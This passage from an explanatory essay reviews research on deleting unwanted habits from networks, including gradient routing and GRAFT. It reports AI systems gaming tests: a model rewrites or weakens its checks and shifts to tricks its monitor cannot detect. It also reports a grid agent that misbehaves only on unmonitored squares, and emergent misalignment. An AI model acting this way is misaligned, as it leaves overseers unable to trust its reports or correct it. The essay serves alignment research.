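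They tested this on an agent in a 5×5 grid with a diamond and a ghost in random squares. The trainers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but in some episodes they couldn't see which of the two it had reached. The agent could see which squares the trainers were monitoring, so it could learn to go to the diamond only when they were checking.

The network had two modules, one for each target, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a target square under oversight, training updated only that target's module and taught the gate to select it. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used the diamond module and switched off the ghost module.

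The resulting agent did better than the alternatives with oversight of only 1% of squares. At 5%, it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight. An agent that only received a penalty for reaching the ghost under oversight learned to avoid ghosts on squares with oversight and go to nearby ghosts on squares without it.

This tests a habit of action and includes the situations in which the ordinarily trained agent misbehaved. But Cloud and colleagues judged the grid agent by its behaviour and ran their relearning tests on language models. In one, they directed updates for 20 virology-related words and word fragments to a small part of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting that part raised the prediction error (the loss) by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary text. They then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it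 on two biology documents. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

A later version of the method is less damaging. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 254 million weights that was trained on Wikipedia, after which the part assigned to biology was deleted. The model then needed 92 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text to match a model with nothing removed. After RMU, 13 million were enough. Models trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, so the deletion was about as hard to undo as leaving those articles out of training. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. This is good evidence that it removes knowledge, but not that it would remove a habit.

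A corner habit would be harder to route, because going to the cheese and going to the corner are the same behaviour when both are in the same direction. If designers trained only the deletable part on these mazes, the rest of the network would learn only from mazes where the directions conflict. In the two-weight model, it would then acquire a push away from the corner. Designers could instead train the rest of the network on equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting mazes, with the deletable part switched off. If that part were left on, the rest of the network might learn to cancel its pull toward the corner, and the cancelling push would remain after deletion.

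### Deleting a habit of cheating

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by a trick its designers didn't intend. Their models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but could also alter the test that checked the answer. A monitor recognised only the crudest trick, replacing the test with one that always passes.

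Penalising an 8-billion-weight model for the trick that the monitor caught made it stop using that trick. The model then removed one of the test's conditions in about 26% of its attempts, and the monitor couldn't detect this. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the habit was gone.

In the new method, GRAFT, the researchers leave the original model's weights unchanged and add two sets of neurons, one of which they later delete. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the deletable set, at double strength. All other attempts update both sets. The monitor doesn't change the reward, so the model has no incentive to hide its tricks from the monitor. In separate "anchor" training, the model practises on programming problems without such loopholes, with the deletable set switched off.

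Before deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. After deletion, tricks of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original's. Without routing, deleting the same set of neurons left tricks in about 22% of attempts, so shrinking the network doesn't fully explain the result.

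The method may have succeeded partly because a model that already cheats in a detectable way gains little by discovering other tricks. Ward and colleagues think this happened in the puzzles, but it can't explain all their results, because in some smaller experiments the model used undetectable tricks throughout training.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to removing a learned habit of action. The switch-off test is also better evidence than improved behaviour alone, because the tricks depended on the deleted neurons. But the deletable neurons were already in place while the habit developed, and the method gives designers no obvious way to move an established habit out of the original weights.

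The researchers also tried routing on a 32-billion-weight model that learned from recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. When prompted to cheat, this model never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated in about 30% of tasks. A model that had only failed to learn cheating should cheat about as often as those two, so the training may have added some resistance to cheating. The experiment used only 99 tasks and one training run per method, and it did not test relearning.

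Deletion can also remove some of the wanted skill, because attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets of neurons, including the set that is later deleted. The anchor training is meant to prevent this. Without it, performance on the wanted task fell almost to zero in two of six simpler environments and below the original model's level in another. In the puzzles, leaving it out made no significant difference.

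### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on, say, dangerous medical advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe its steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations change.
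2. Find the main directions of change, and have a person or another model read the texts that activate each one most strongly.
3. Choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while removing those directions from its activations.
5. Lift the block when training ends.

If h is the list of activations in a layer and the columns of Q are the chosen directions, the fourth step replaces h with h − QQᵀh. This sets the activations along those directions to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new training can't use those directions to fit the data.

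*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes the original results as a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment in two models, with 24 and 32 billion weights. It also points out that the method took work, because each model needed its own tool for breaking activations into interpretable pieces, and people had to interpret those pieces.

Riché and colleagues tested their own version of the method on nine combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as flattery or hate speech. On average, its trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one was worse than that of the best methods. The uncertainty was large, and they derived the directions from different data than the original method uses.

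These traits are tendencies in what a model writes, so they are closer to habits than knowledge is, but they don't involve moving towards a goal. The researchers measured how often the traits appeared and looked for prompts that might bring them back, but they didn't test whether a mechanism for the trait remained.

The method seems better suited to preventing a habit than to removing one. Suppose designers could block the corner direction in a network that already has b = 3. The output wouldn't depend on b during retraining, so training wouldn't change b. The network would learn to find the cheese, but the old pull would return at full strength once the block was lifted. If the network started with b = 0, the same procedure would keep it there. A permanent block would suppress an existing habit, but the designers would first need to find the right direction, which nobody has yet done for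 the maze network.

Riché and colleagues first train a detachable set of weights to produce the unwanted trait. They then attach these weights and keep them fixed while the model learns its task. Because the extra weights already supply the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The researchers detach the extra weights at the end. The simplest version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than some rival methods. Like concept ablation, the method works against habits that are still forming.

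### Is removal worth the cost?

A corner bias can be useful when the cheese is hard to see. Suppose the cheese signal is only C = 0.2 and two networks have a = 8, one with b = 3 and the other with b = 0. If the cheese and the corner lie the same way, the biased network takes the right path 99% of the time and the unbiased one 83%. If they lie in different directions, the biased network takes the right path 20% of the time and the unbiased one still 83%. The biased network does better overall as long as fewer than about one maze in five contains a conflict. These figures are calculated from the toy model, not measured in an experiment, but the same reasoning applies to any shortcut that is usually right.

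Deletion can also damage skills that depend on the same parts of the network, as switching off channel 121 everywhere probably would. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may inevitably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing might improve the trade-off. If a designer knows that future mazes will resemble the training mazes, leaving a small pull toward the corner could be sensible.

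The case for removal is stronger when future conditions are uncertain. If half of the mazes with faint cheese contain a conflict, the biased network in the example succeeds 59% of the time, while the unbiased one still succeeds 83%.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with three common remedies for emergent misalignment in language models: mixing harmless examples into the harmful ones, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it unasked. All three could appear to work in standard tests. But with the right cue in the prompt, the treated models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones, and the researchers found it hard to predict which cues would do this. The second remedy is especially relevant here because it retrains the model after the habit has formed.

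The value of removing a habit depends on what the habit does when it returns. A mouse that sometimes runs to an empty corner loses a little reward, which may not justify training a new network or risking the mouse's other skills. Removal matters more for the grid agent that went to ghosts when nobody was checking. Its good behaviour under oversight was no evidence of how it would behave without oversight, so more tests under oversight wouldn't have made it safer to use.
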